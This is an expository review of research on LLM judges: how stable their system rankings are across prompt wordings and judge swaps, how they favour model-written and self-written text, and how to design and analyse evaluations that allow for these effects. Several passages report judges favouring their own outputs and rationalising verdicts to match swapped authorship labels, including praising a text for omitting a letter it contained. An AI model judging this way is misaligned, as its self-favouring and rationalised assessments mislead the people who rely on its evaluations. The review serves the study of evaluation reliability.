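Judges often rank systems well even when their individual verdicts are poor. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had nine models answer 400 trivia questions. People, thirteen LLM judges and simple programs then marked the responses against a list of accepted answers. The small judge Mistral 7B reached only 0.66 in agreement with the human marks on Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement much as Cohen's κ does. A program that only checked whether a response contained an accepted answer reached 0.64. Yet their rankings of the nine models correlated with the human ranking at ρ = 0.98 and 0.99, about as well as GPT-4 Turbo's.

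Thakur and colleagues compare such a judge to a very strict teacher, who gives everyone lower marks but keeps the students in order. The two-level formula explains why the order can stay the same. These judges labeled answers only "correct" or "incorrect", and if their errors were similar across the nine models, the ranking would not change. The models were also easy to tell apart, since they ranged from a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 to GPT-4 Turbo.

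The study also tried four judge prompts, ranging from a bare 45-token request to a 301-token prompt with guidelines and examples. The best judges agreed with people about equally well under all four, while weaker judges agreed less as the instructions grew longer. These results are for agreement on single answers. The system rankings used only one prompt per judge, so they show that a mediocre judge can rank systems well, but they are only indirect evidence that changing the prompt would leave the ranking unchanged.

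A larger test used systems that were harder to separate. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, compared 48 judge configurations on 63 systems, each of which had answered the same 500 requests. The reference was a human ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Eight of the judges were reward models, which are models trained to output a quality score. The other 40 were ten LLMs, each asked in four ways:

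- for a score from 0 to 100
- for one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good"
- whether the answer was good, with the probability of "yes" as the score
- whether the answer was better than one by an older GPT-4 model

The best configuration, Qwen2.5-72B with the five labels, reached a τ of 0.83. The 63 systems form 1,953 pairs, and this judge put about 166 of them in the wrong order. The tenth-best model reached 0.78. These figures are somewhat inflated because each comes from the way of asking and the method of combining scores that worked best for that model.

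The type of judgment requested mattered nearly as much as which LLM did the judging. Scores and labels worked best overall, and comparison with the older model did worse for every LLM except GPT-4o. Replacing the question and the scale is a bigger change than adding a persona, but the result shows that the prompt can matter at the system level too.

Gera and colleagues measured how closely judges agree with the human ranking, and close agreement with it also limits how much two judges can disagree with each other. A judge with a τ of 0.82 orders 9% of system pairs differently from the human ranking. Two such judges can differ from each other on at most 18% of pairs, so the τ between them is at least 0.64. It could be as high as 1 if both differ from the human ranking on the same pairs.

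*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares judge prompts with one another and provides the most direct evidence that rankings are stable. Two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, judged solutions to research-level mathematics problems under three prompts. One asked for a score from 1 to 10, another used a proof-grading scale from 0 to 7, and the third asked only whether the solution was correct. Spearman's ρ between the resulting rankings ranged from 0.912 to 0.961, even though the rubric and the scale both changed.

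Two features of the test made this result more likely. Son and colleagues had the judge score every solution 64 times under each prompt and averaged the scores, which removes most of the noise and turns even a yes-or-no verdict into a fine-grained scale. They also ranked correct and wrong solutions instead of systems. Two systems that solve 60% and 62% of the problems would be much closer together than a correct proof and a wrong one.

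*The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) raises a related objection to how researchers validate judges. Developers mostly use a judge to compare versions of similar ability, but the usual tests of judges include systems that differ much more in ability and are easier to rank.

### Rankings that moved

Marketing ideas are a harder test because the systems are closely matched and people disagree about what is creative. In *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), 678 advertising professionals compared responses from 16 models. Based on their ranking, the best model would beat the worst only 61% of the time. Three LLM judges then compared the same responses under three prompts. One came from a strategist's brief, one rewarded surprise, and one, adapted from EQ-Bench, balanced originality with craft. The table shows Spearman's ρ between the judges' rankings and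 the human ranking.

| Task given to the systems | Judge | Strategist prompt | Surprise prompt | EQ-Bench prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.482 | 0.359 | 0.238 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.432 | 0.326 | 0.353 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.321 | 0.247 | 0.241 |
| Wild ideas | Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.597 | 0.597 | 0.629 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.409 | 0.409 | 0.565 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.338 | 0.265 | 0.300 |
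| Insights | Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.309 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.168 | 0.218 | 0.521 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.129 | 0.041 | 0.144 |

The paper uses "prompt types" for the three tasks given to the systems, so its statements about differences between prompt types do not refer to the judge prompts. The effect of the judge prompt appears across each row. It is largest for GPT-4o on insights, where ρ rises from 0.168 to 0.521. No single prompt is best, since the EQ-Bench prompt that helped GPT-4o there gave Claude its lowest agreement on ideas. (Two of the wild-ideas figures are identical under the first two prompts, which may be a copying error.)

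Bhat and colleagues write that a change of rubric "materially re-orders systems", but they also describe the orders under the three prompts as broadly similar. Their correlations are compatible with both descriptions. If two rankings correlate with a third at 0.168 and 0.521, their correlation with each other can be at most 0.93. For 16 systems, that means a root-mean-square shift of at least 1.7 places. GPT-4o's ranking on insights must therefore have changed noticeably between the two prompts, but the correlations alone cannot show whether it changed much more.

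Some of the movement is probably noise. The human ranking of such similar systems is uncertain too, and two random orders of 16 systems would often reach a ρ of 0.25. The judge also rates different qualities under each of the three prompts, so a system with surprising but unpolished ideas should rank higher under one prompt and lower under another.

In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey, an engineer at the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, reports a test that changed only the template for pairwise comparisons. One model compared haiku in pairs, and a program ranked the haiku from its verdicts using Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. A new template "significantly reshuffled" the haiku, with a "crossover score" of 66, where lower is better.

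The result is a useful warning that many pairwise verdicts do not necessarily produce a stable ranking, but it is weak evidence about systems. The test ranked single poems, which may have been almost equally good, and the essay gives neither the number of haiku nor the highest possible crossover score. It also reports no rerun with the original template, so some of the changes in rank may not be due to the wording.

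### Changing the judge instead of the prompt

The effect of changing the prompt can be compared with how far the ranking moves when the prompt stays the same and the judge changes. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, a preregistered study, Han and Kim (2026) fixed their hypotheses and methods before collecting the results, and found that even pairwise rankings can change a great deal with a new judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, had predicted that a new judge would disturb absolute scores more than pairwise results.

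Five judges compared pairs of answers from 4,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, covering nine systems. All received the same prompt, which called the judge an "impartial evaluator" and asked for a short justification before the verdict. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a split decision counted as a tie. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so

pairs in a different order = 36 × (1 − τ) / 2

| Judge | Cohen's κ with single votes | τ with the human ranking | Pairs in a different order | Same result in all three runs |
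|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 2 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 2 | 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 6 | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 6 | 86.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 15 | 80.7% |

Han and Kim predicted a median τ above 0.8, but it was 0.667. Since Haiku differs from the human ranking on 2 pairs of systems and Luna on 15, the two judges must differ from each other on at least 13. Replacing Haiku with Luna would therefore reorder more than a third of the pairs, even with the same prompt.

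The study varied the judge but not the prompt, so it cannot show what effect a different persona or explanation request would have. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, while Opus and Sonnet reasoned briefly, so Han and Kim cannot say whether Luna's result reflects the model or this setting. The human votes record the answer that users of the site preferred, not necessarily the more correct one. The two larger Claude models agreed with the voters less than Haiku did, perhaps because they applied different criteria.

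The values of τ are also imprecise because there are only nine systems. Each is within the range expected if the judge disagreed just as often but at random. But other results point to systematic differences. On a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, Luna scored Anthropic's systems 0.245 higher than the voters did, and Haiku scored them 0.104 lower. Like a prompt-by-system interaction, such differences raise some systems and lower others.

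More data does not remove such differences. On the 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference, 25 verdicts were enough for Haiku and Flash-Lite to find the preferred system reliably in 22 cases. On 16 of the pairs, Luna failed to do so at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts per pair. An evaluator who gets an unstable order should check whether it settles as the sample grows. If the order settles but differs between judges or prompts, more verdicts will measure the disagreement more precisely without removing it.

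How much the ranking changes can also depend on which score the evaluator ranks by. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of how well models personalise their answers, compared the rankings of 11 models after changing the judge from GPT-5.4-mini to GPT-5.6-sol and keeping the same judge prompt. Spearman's ρ between the two rankings was 0.91 for the main score and 0.66 for the share of answerable questions that the models got right. The second figure is probably the better guide to the judge's influence, because the main score seems to include unanswerable questions, which a keyword program marked both times, so changing the judge could not affect those marks.

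Agreement between two judges is only partly reassuring, because both can make the same mistake. In the study by Han and Kim, Haiku and Flash-Lite, which come from different companies, reached the same conclusion on all 23 clear pairs. They were right on 22 and wrong on the other, and only the human votes revealed the error.

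## Comparing human-written with model-generated text today

The 2023 experiment compared human-written stories with weak ones from GPT-2. Models now write far better, so we can no longer assume that an LLM judge, or a human reader, will rate the human text higher.

### Four judge prompts and newer stories

Chhun and colleagues ran the closest follow-up in 2024. They took story ideas from the same Reddit collection and compared stories by people, by GPT-2 and other older models, and by five newer open models. Four LLM judges rated the stories from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as coherence and surprise. The judges worked under four prompts:

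- a request for a rating
- the same request with an explanation request
- the explanation request plus the detailed guidelines that human raters had followed
- the explanation request plus a human-written story on the same idea, for reference

The table shows each judge's average rating and its system-level τ with the human raters, averaged over the six qualities. ChatGPT's ratings look low partly because it did not rate the newer models' stories.

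| Judge | Result | Rating only | Explanation | With guidelines | With human story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga-13B | Average rating | 3.48 | 3.38 | 3.06 | 3.28 |
| | τ | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Llama-13B | Average rating | 3.48 | 3.52 | 3.21 | 2.82 |
| | τ | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | Average rating | 3.47 | 3.51 | 3.46 | 3.28 |
| | τ | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| ChatGPT | Average rating | 1.52 | 1.47 | 1.62 | 1.60 |
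| | τ | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.53 |

Asking for an explanation changed no average by more than 0.10 points. A small effect is expected because the prompts ended with "Rating:", which encourages the judge to give the number before the reasons. Only Beluga-13B ranked the systems noticeably better when asked for an explanation.

Adding the guidelines lowered τ by 0.04 to 0.18 for all four judges, even though the human raters had used the same guidelines. Small judges may have had trouble applying them. Under the guideline for surprise, for example, an ending scores 1 if it is obvious from the start or if it makes no sense.

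Compared with the explanation request alone, including the human reference story raised τ for three judges and lowered it for Beluga-13B. It also tended to lower agreement on single stories, which was already weak (an average τ of 0.16 to 0.25 with the simplest prompt).

The next table shows how two of the judges rated the sources with the simplest prompt, averaged over the six qualities.

| Source of the stories | Beluga-13B's rating | Mistral-7B's rating |
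|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | 4.08 | 3.92 |
| Platypus2-70B | 4.01 | 3.93 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.95 | 3.92 |
| Llama-7B | 3.95 | 3.83 |
| Beluga-13B | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| People | 3.42 | 3.46 |
| GPT-2 | 2.63 | 2.64 |

Both judges reproduced the 2023 order, rating the human-written stories about 0.8 points above GPT-2's. But they rated the human stories 0.37 to 0.66 points below those of all five newer models, including one with only 7 billion parameters.

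Chhun and colleagues had no human ratings of the newer models' stories. They trusted the two judges because both had ranked the older systems much as people did. That comparison could not reveal whether a judge overrates all fluent model prose, because the older models wrote little of it. They also report the human stories' rank only for the simplest prompt, so their results do not show whether asking for an explanation would have changed it.

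A judge could rank model text above human text because the model text is better, because the judge favours a familiar style, or because the prompt reveals or implies who wrote it. Testing these explanations requires different controls.

### Whether the text is better

An evaluator can check whether the text is better by asking people to rate the same texts without telling them who wrote them. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, did this with 100 human-written stories from the Reddit collection and 100 by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models. As the judge, they used Llama-3.3-70B, which had written none of the stories. They gave it the neutral role of "objective text evaluator" and asked for a score followed by a short justification. The table shows the gap on a five-point scale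 for six of the eleven qualities, where a positive gap here means that the models' stories scored higher.

| Quality | Gap, human readers | Gap, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Elaboration | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Authenticity | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Fluency | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Novelty | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | 0.13 |

The judge scored the models' stories significantly higher than the human-written ones on all eleven qualities, while the readers did so only on authenticity and elaboration. These counts exaggerate the disagreement. On overall creativity, the judge and the readers favored the models' stories by almost the same amount, but only the judge's gap was significant, because its scores hardly varied. It gave every model-written story a 5 for creativity and for five other qualities. The sizes of the gaps still suggest that the judge is biased toward the models'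 stories. Averaged over all eleven qualities, its gap was 0.40 points and the readers' was 0.14, and on novelty the two gaps differed by more than three standard errors.

So many perfect scores also make the judge useless for ranking the five models against each other on those qualities.

The human ratings are a rough reference. Each story had about two readers, and 91% of readers were native Italian speakers, who could choose to read the stories in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written stories, which may have made them read more like model prose and narrowed the gap readers saw.

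A larger problem is that people disagree systematically about good writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same task. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared unlabelled human and model excerpts, and no writer judged their own excerpts.

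The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing a model's excerpt with the odds of choosing a human one. If readers choose the model's excerpt with probability p, then

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

The experts' odds ratio for writing quality was 0.13, so p, the share of comparisons in which they chose the model's excerpt, is about 27%. The paper describes this as roughly an eight-fold preference for human writing, but the experts chose the human excerpt less than three times as often as the model's. The table shows all four writing-quality results converted to p.

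| Readers | Chose the prompted models' excerpt | Chose the fine-tuned model's excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | 57% | 70% |

The fine-tuned model was ChatGPT trained further on one author's complete works. That training reversed the experts' preference, although the human excerpts came from equally skilled writers. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The experts may therefore have disliked the prompted models' recognisable habits, such as clichés, more than machine writing itself.

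*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analysed the reasons that readers gave. Lay readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, while experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives and devices such as imagery. An LLM judge that rewards smooth prose could therefore agree with lay readers but disagree with experts. Its judgement that one text is better means little unless the evaluator has decided whose opinion it should predict.

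These models are now old, and experts might respond differently to current ones. But in *LitReview Arena* (2026), a comparison of literature reviews, experts still ranked human drafts above those by AI systems. A Qwen judge, however, gave GPT-5.2's drafts an Elo score of 2,490 and the human drafts 310. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the human drafts would almost never win. The same judge agreed moderately well with experts on whether a review covered the right papers (ρ = 0.55), but was poor at distinguishing sound analysis from plausible errors.

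### Whether the judge favours a familiar style

A preference for familiar style is easiest to see when the content stays the same. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of texts describing the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which item they would recommend. The researchers showed each pair in both orders. The table shows how often people and LLMs chose the item with the model's text.

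| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: LLMs | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Paper | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Film | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

LLMs chose the model's version more often than people did in five of the six comparisons. People also liked GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, so only the amount by which the LLMs' preference exceeds people's counts as evidence of bias. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) define the bias this way in *Reply to Yu et al*. They suggest that a familiar prose style may create a halo effect, making the item itself seem better.

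However, only six people rated each kind of item, so the size of the excess is uncertain. The content was also not fully controlled, because the model wrote each film summary from only the title and year and may have emphasised different parts of the plot.

A narrower form of this bias is self-preference, in which a judge favours its own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found it in GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2. These models rated their own news summaries above those by other models and people, although human raters saw no difference in quality. When the researchers trained models to become better or worse at recognising their own text, self-preference rose and fell with that ability. Other studies surveyed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) report that judges also favour models from the same family, or models that behave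 similarly. But in Han and Kim's judge-swap study, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored Anthropic's systems lower than human voters did.

A judge can also appear to favour itself when it is simply unsure. If a question is too hard for a model, it may write a poor answer and then fail to recognise a better one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior answer from another model:

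self-preference = chance of choosing its own inferior answer − chance of choosing the other model's inferior answer

On a set of general requests, Llama-3.1-8B chose its own inferior answers with an average probability of 39.1% and the replacements with a probability of about 32.3%, which leaves 6.8 points of self-preference. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent bias. Some judges still showed a clear bias, including Gemma-2-9B at 22.9 points. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that asking a judge to reason first reduces self-preference.

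This control cannot detect a general preference for model-written prose. A judge that favours anything an LLM writes will favour the replacement as much as its own answer, so the difference will be zero even if the judge would rate both above a human-written answer. Testing for this preference requires human readers or versions of the same text in different styles.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) controls for quality in another way, by comparing a judge's ranking of its own medical answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Removing the rubric from the prompt did not weaken the effect.

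Self-preference seems to disappear when judges have no prose to recognise. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten current models each picked sets of 20 story constraints from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rated all the sets from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 rated its own sets 1.09 points higher than the other models' sets, but nearly every other judge rated Kimi's sets highly too. After adjustment for set quality and judge severity, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, excluding two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

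This fits the idea that self-preference works through wording, but does not prove it, since choosing constraints is a different task from writing a story. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and answer in a preferred way, made models' own stories more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable stories when they acted as judges. This complicates the idea, because it shows that how a model writes is an imperfect guide to what it will favour.

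### Whether the prompt reveals the author

An evaluator can test the effect of authorship information by keeping the texts the same and changing only the labels. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. People and 13 LLM judges then judged which version better matched the intended style. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version.

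| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| LLM judges | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Without labels, the LLM judges had no overall preference. Swapping the labels moved their choices by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for people. The original labels named Queneau, whose fame might have helped him, but the effect remained with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". When 14 models judged stories written by all 14, the effect was 25.8 points.

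Asking the judges to explain their choices did not stop the labels from influencing them. They gave their reasons after choosing, and swapping the labels reversed the choice in 32.5% of the paired cases. In 96% of those reversals, at least one argument also switched to favoring the other text. One exercise banned the letter "e", but GPT-4's version contained it nine times, and one LLM judge still praised that version for "effectively omitting" the letter. The LLM judges chose it 28.9% of the time with correct labels and 63.9% of the time when it was labeled as human-written.

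Labels can also raise a judge's scores. In a second experiment by Chae and colleagues, the prompt described a set of constraints as either the judge's own selection or another language model's. The "own" label raised the average score by about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale, regardless of who had actually chosen the set. In the medical study, by contrast, naming the models reduced self-preference by about 8%.

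Authorship information can come from a file name instead of the instructions. In a pilot for *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), a judge scored the same document 0.239 points lower when the file name attributed it to an LLM instead of a person.

A prompt can also imply authorship without stating it. The last of Chhun and colleagues' four prompts called one text the "human story" and the other the "target story", which suggests that a person did not write the target. Three of the four judges gave lower average ratings with this prompt than with the explanation request alone. The hint may have lowered the ratings, but so may the comparison with a better story. Calling the human story "another story" would separate the two effects.

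Correctly labeling model text as AI-written in the prompt will usually lower its rank. Disclosure is therefore unlikely to explain the high scores that model text receives in blind tests, and it could hide a preference for model prose.

### What is known about the judge's prompt

No recent study appears to vary both persona and explanation requests while comparing human-written text with text from frontier models. Tutone and colleagues used one judge prompt throughout. Laurito and colleagues used one for each kind of item and left other prompts to future research. *CLIN* (2026) comes closer by varying the judge's prompt on 100 human-written Persian literary texts and 100 generated by GPT-3.5, but the generated texts do not represent current models.

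In the 2023 experiment, the persona and the explanation request typically changed a gap by 0.064 points. If they had a similar effect on the judge used by Tutone and colleagues, then, as a rough guess, the models would easily keep their 0.70-point lead on novelty, but their 0.10-point lead on creativity would be less secure. A severity instruction could matter most on qualities where every model-written story already has a 5 and can only lose points.

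How a criterion is defined may matter more than a persona or an explanation request. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) asked people which of two stories, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, was kitschier. Readers chose GPT-4o's story in 59.5% of ratings overall, but those who defined kitsch as emotionally charged content chose it in 85.1%. The readers chose their own definitions, so some of the difference may reflect their tastes. Still, if an evaluator asks an LLM judge about "creativity" or "quality" without defining the word, the definition the judge applies could determine whether the human or the model ranks first.

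## Planning and reporting an evaluation that allows for prompt effects

An evaluator should fix the criterion, scale and rubric before writing any judge prompts. A criterion such as "how easily a general reader can follow the story" specifies both the quality to be rated and whose opinion the judge should predict.

The next step is to write several prompts that ask for the same judgment. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on planning LLM ratings, recommends writing six to ten wordings and having two experts check that they are equivalent before any rating begins. The wordings can differ in the order of the instructions or in how they describe the judge's role, but not in the criterion. The set can therefore include a neutral persona but not a strict one.

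Explanation requests are harder to classify. Kishore counts the output format as an acceptable variation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, prefers to treat written reasoning as a separate part of the design, since it can affect how a program reads the answers and even what they measure. One of Messing's tests shows the risk. Four prompts for a multiple-choice benchmark produced accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and the prompt accounted for only 2.7% of the error variance. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers broke off early. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70%. It makes sense to include explanation requests but be ready to report them separately.

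### Running every combination

In a crossed design, the judge rates every system on the same items under every prompt. An item is a request that all the systems answer, such as a story idea. With 3 systems, 5 prompts and 200 items, this takes 3 × 5 × 200 = 3,000 calls. Repeating one prompt unchanged adds 3 × 200 = 600 calls, for a total of 3,600. The table shows invented average scores for such an evaluation.

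| Prompt | System A | System B | System C | Gap, A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, score only | 4.02 | 3.95 | 3.61 | 0.07 |
| Reworded, score only | 3.98 | 3.93 | 3.60 | 0.05 |
| Persona, score only | 4.10 | 3.99 | 3.66 | 0.11 |
| Plain, reasons first | 3.71 | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.03 |
| Persona, reasons first | 3.74 | 3.75 | 3.33 | −0.01 |
| Average | 3.91 | 3.86 | 3.49 | 0.05 |

C comes last under every prompt, but A and B swap places under the fifth. Across the prompts, the gap between A and B averages 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.045. This standard deviation is the evaluator's first estimate of the prompt-by-system interaction for that pair.

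The evaluator can use the repeated prompt to estimate rerun noise and subtract it. For each item, the evaluator calculates how much the difference between A's and B's scores changed between runs. If these changes have a standard deviation of 0.2, rerun noise gives a single gap a standard deviation of 0.2/√(2 × 200) = 0.01. Removing it lowers the estimate only slightly, from 0.045 to √(0.045² − 0.01²) = 0.044. Some of the remaining variation may still come from the choice of items, since a prompt can affect the scores on some items more than others.

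Repeating a rating is useful only if the judge runs again. When Anand (2026) first repeated a large set of ratings for *Ask Which, Not How Good*, 99.8% of the repeats were copies of earlier responses stored by the service that passed on the requests. These copies would have made the judges look almost perfectly consistent. Evaluators should switch off caching and check that each response has a new identifier.

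A judge that gives the same answer on every rerun at temperature 0 can still be sensitive to the prompt's wording. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* reports that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 almost eliminated disagreement between reruns for one Qwen model, but made its dependence on the prompt nearly five times as large. For example, suppose a judge prefers text A 60% of the time under one prompt and 40% under another. At temperature 0 it always takes the more likely answer, so it picks A every time under the first prompt and never under the second.

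### What averaging over prompts achieves

Suppose that A's true lead over B, averaged over all the prompts an evaluator might reasonably write, is 0.05, and that the lead varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.045. Then

chance of the wrong order = Φ(−0.05 / (0.045/√number of prompts))

This is 13% for one prompt and 0.6% for the average of five.

The calculation assumes that the leads are normally distributed, that the prompts are independent draws from that distribution, and that there are enough items to make their noise negligible. It also treats the true values as known, while a real evaluator has only estimates. With five prompts, the 95% interval for A's average lead runs from −0.006 to 0.106, even before accounting for noise from the items. That interval includes zero, which is one reason to write more than five prompts.

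Independence is doubtful in the example. A leads by an average of 0.077 under the three score-only prompts and by 0.01 under the two that ask for reasons first. If the request for reasons causes this difference, A's average lead depends on how many prompts of each kind the evaluator wrote. With one score-only prompt and four that ask for reasons, it would be about 0.02. Reporting the two figures separately is more informative than averaging them.

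The number of items matters too. Ignoring some smaller terms, the standard error of an average gap is

√(item variance / number of items + prompt variance / number of prompts)

If the difference between A's and B's scores varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 0.6, then with 200 items and five prompts the standard error of the mean difference is √(0.6²/200 + 0.045²/5) = 0.047. Averaging over five prompts instead of using one lowers the chance of ranking A and B in the wrong order from 21% to 14%. Most of the remaining error comes from variation between items.

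With one prompt, the chance of the wrong order can't fall below 13%, however many items are added. Messing found the same problem in 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Once the sample reached 2,000 comparisons, the usual 95% interval from one judge and one prompt contained the average result over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time. A larger sample made the interval narrower but left it centred on the result for that one judge and prompt.

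An evaluator with plenty of items can divide them among the prompts. Splitting 1,000 items evenly among five prompts also takes 3,000 calls if the judge rates all three systems' texts for an item under the same prompt. The standard error falls to about √(0.6²/1000 + 0.045²/5) = 0.028, and the chance of the wrong order falls to 4%, but the systems must write five times as many texts. The crossed design remains better for a pilot because it shows how each prompt affects the same texts.

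Repeating every prompt would be a poor use of the budget. In Kishore's worked example, which uses simulated ratings, having the same model rate each text five times under the same prompt raised a reliability coefficient (maximum 1) only from 0.74 to 0.78. Four ratings spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

Adding a second judge may help more than adding another prompt. Anand had nine judges rate 42 or more systems from 0 to 5 on four sets of items. With one judge and 30 items, the smallest difference between systems that the evaluation could reliably detect was 0.58 to 1.24 points, depending on the set. Even with unlimited items, it would have been 0.40 to 1.09 points, because the judges disagreed about which systems were better. These figures are somewhat high because the nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an old one and a duplicate. They also apply only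 to claims about LLM judges in general, so an evaluator who finds system A ahead by 0.05 points with one judge can still claim that this judge prefers A, but not that another judge would.

### An interval for each rank

Bootstrapping can give an interval for each system's rank that allows for the choice of prompts as well as items. The evaluator draws 200 items at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and draws five prompts from the original five in the same way. Using the same drawn items for every system, the evaluator averages each system's scores over the drawn items and prompts, ranks the systems, and repeats the whole process several thousand times. Cutting off the lowest and highest 2.5% of a system's ranks leaves a 95% interval.

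Resampling both items and prompts matters, because resampling only the items treats the chosen prompts as the only possible ones. But with only five prompts, the interval will still be too narrow, because resampling them understates their contribution to the variance by about a fifth. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated small evaluations and found such intervals overconfident in nearly every setting. The paper therefore advises against them for samples of fewer than 100 items, and five prompts are a far smaller sample.

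*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) offers an alternative that treats the order of two systems as resolved only if the interval for the gap between them excludes zero. A system's best possible rank is then one more than the number of systems resolved above it, and its worst is the total number of systems minus the number resolved below it.

In the example, the interval for A's lead over B is 0.05 ± 1.96 × 0.047, or −0.04 to 0.14, so their order is unresolved. Both lead C by at least 0.37 on average, which is much larger than the noise. A and B could therefore each rank first or second, and C ranks third. If the evaluator wants 95% confidence in all the ranks at once, the intervals for the gaps must be wider, because each extra comparison adds a chance of error.

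### Checking the judge with item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the exam questions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply it to judges by treating each text as a student and each version of the judge prompt as a question. The probability that a text gets a rating of k or higher is

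P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the text's quality, which is the same under every prompt. Each prompt has its own α, which measures how sharply its ratings separate better texts from worse ones, and its own βₖ, the quality at which a text has a 50% chance of getting a rating of at least k. A stricter prompt has higher βₖ, and a noisier one has a lower α.

Choi and colleagues gave seven judges an original prompt and three altered versions, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. They then checked marginal reliability and prompt consistency. Marginal reliability is the share of the variation in estimated quality (θ) that is not estimation error, and they require more than 0.7. To check prompt consistency, they measure how much θ varies among texts with the same rating under each prompt. The standard deviation of this spread across the four prompts,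 divided by its mean, should be below 0.10.

GPT-4o passed both checks on three of the four SummEval qualities but failed on coherence, where its consistency figure was 0.29. GPT-4o-mini's figure ranged from 0.04 on relevance to 0.92 on consistency with the article. Choi and colleagues suggest that detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning make judges less sensitive to the prompt. With both, GPT-4o's figure fell from 0.28 to 0.01 when it rated how natural dialogue responses were. But GPT-4o-mini's rose from 0.11 to 0.47 on the same task, so the advice needs testing with each judge.

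These checks can expose a bad judge, but passing them does not show that a ranking is reliable. The consistency figure compares only the amount of spread under each prompt, so four prompts that disturbed the ratings by the same amount but favoured different systems could pass. The estimate of θ also includes any error that all the prompts share.

A related model exists for pairwise comparisons by several judges. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each system a score s and each judge a sharpness γ, so that

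P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s_A − s_B)))

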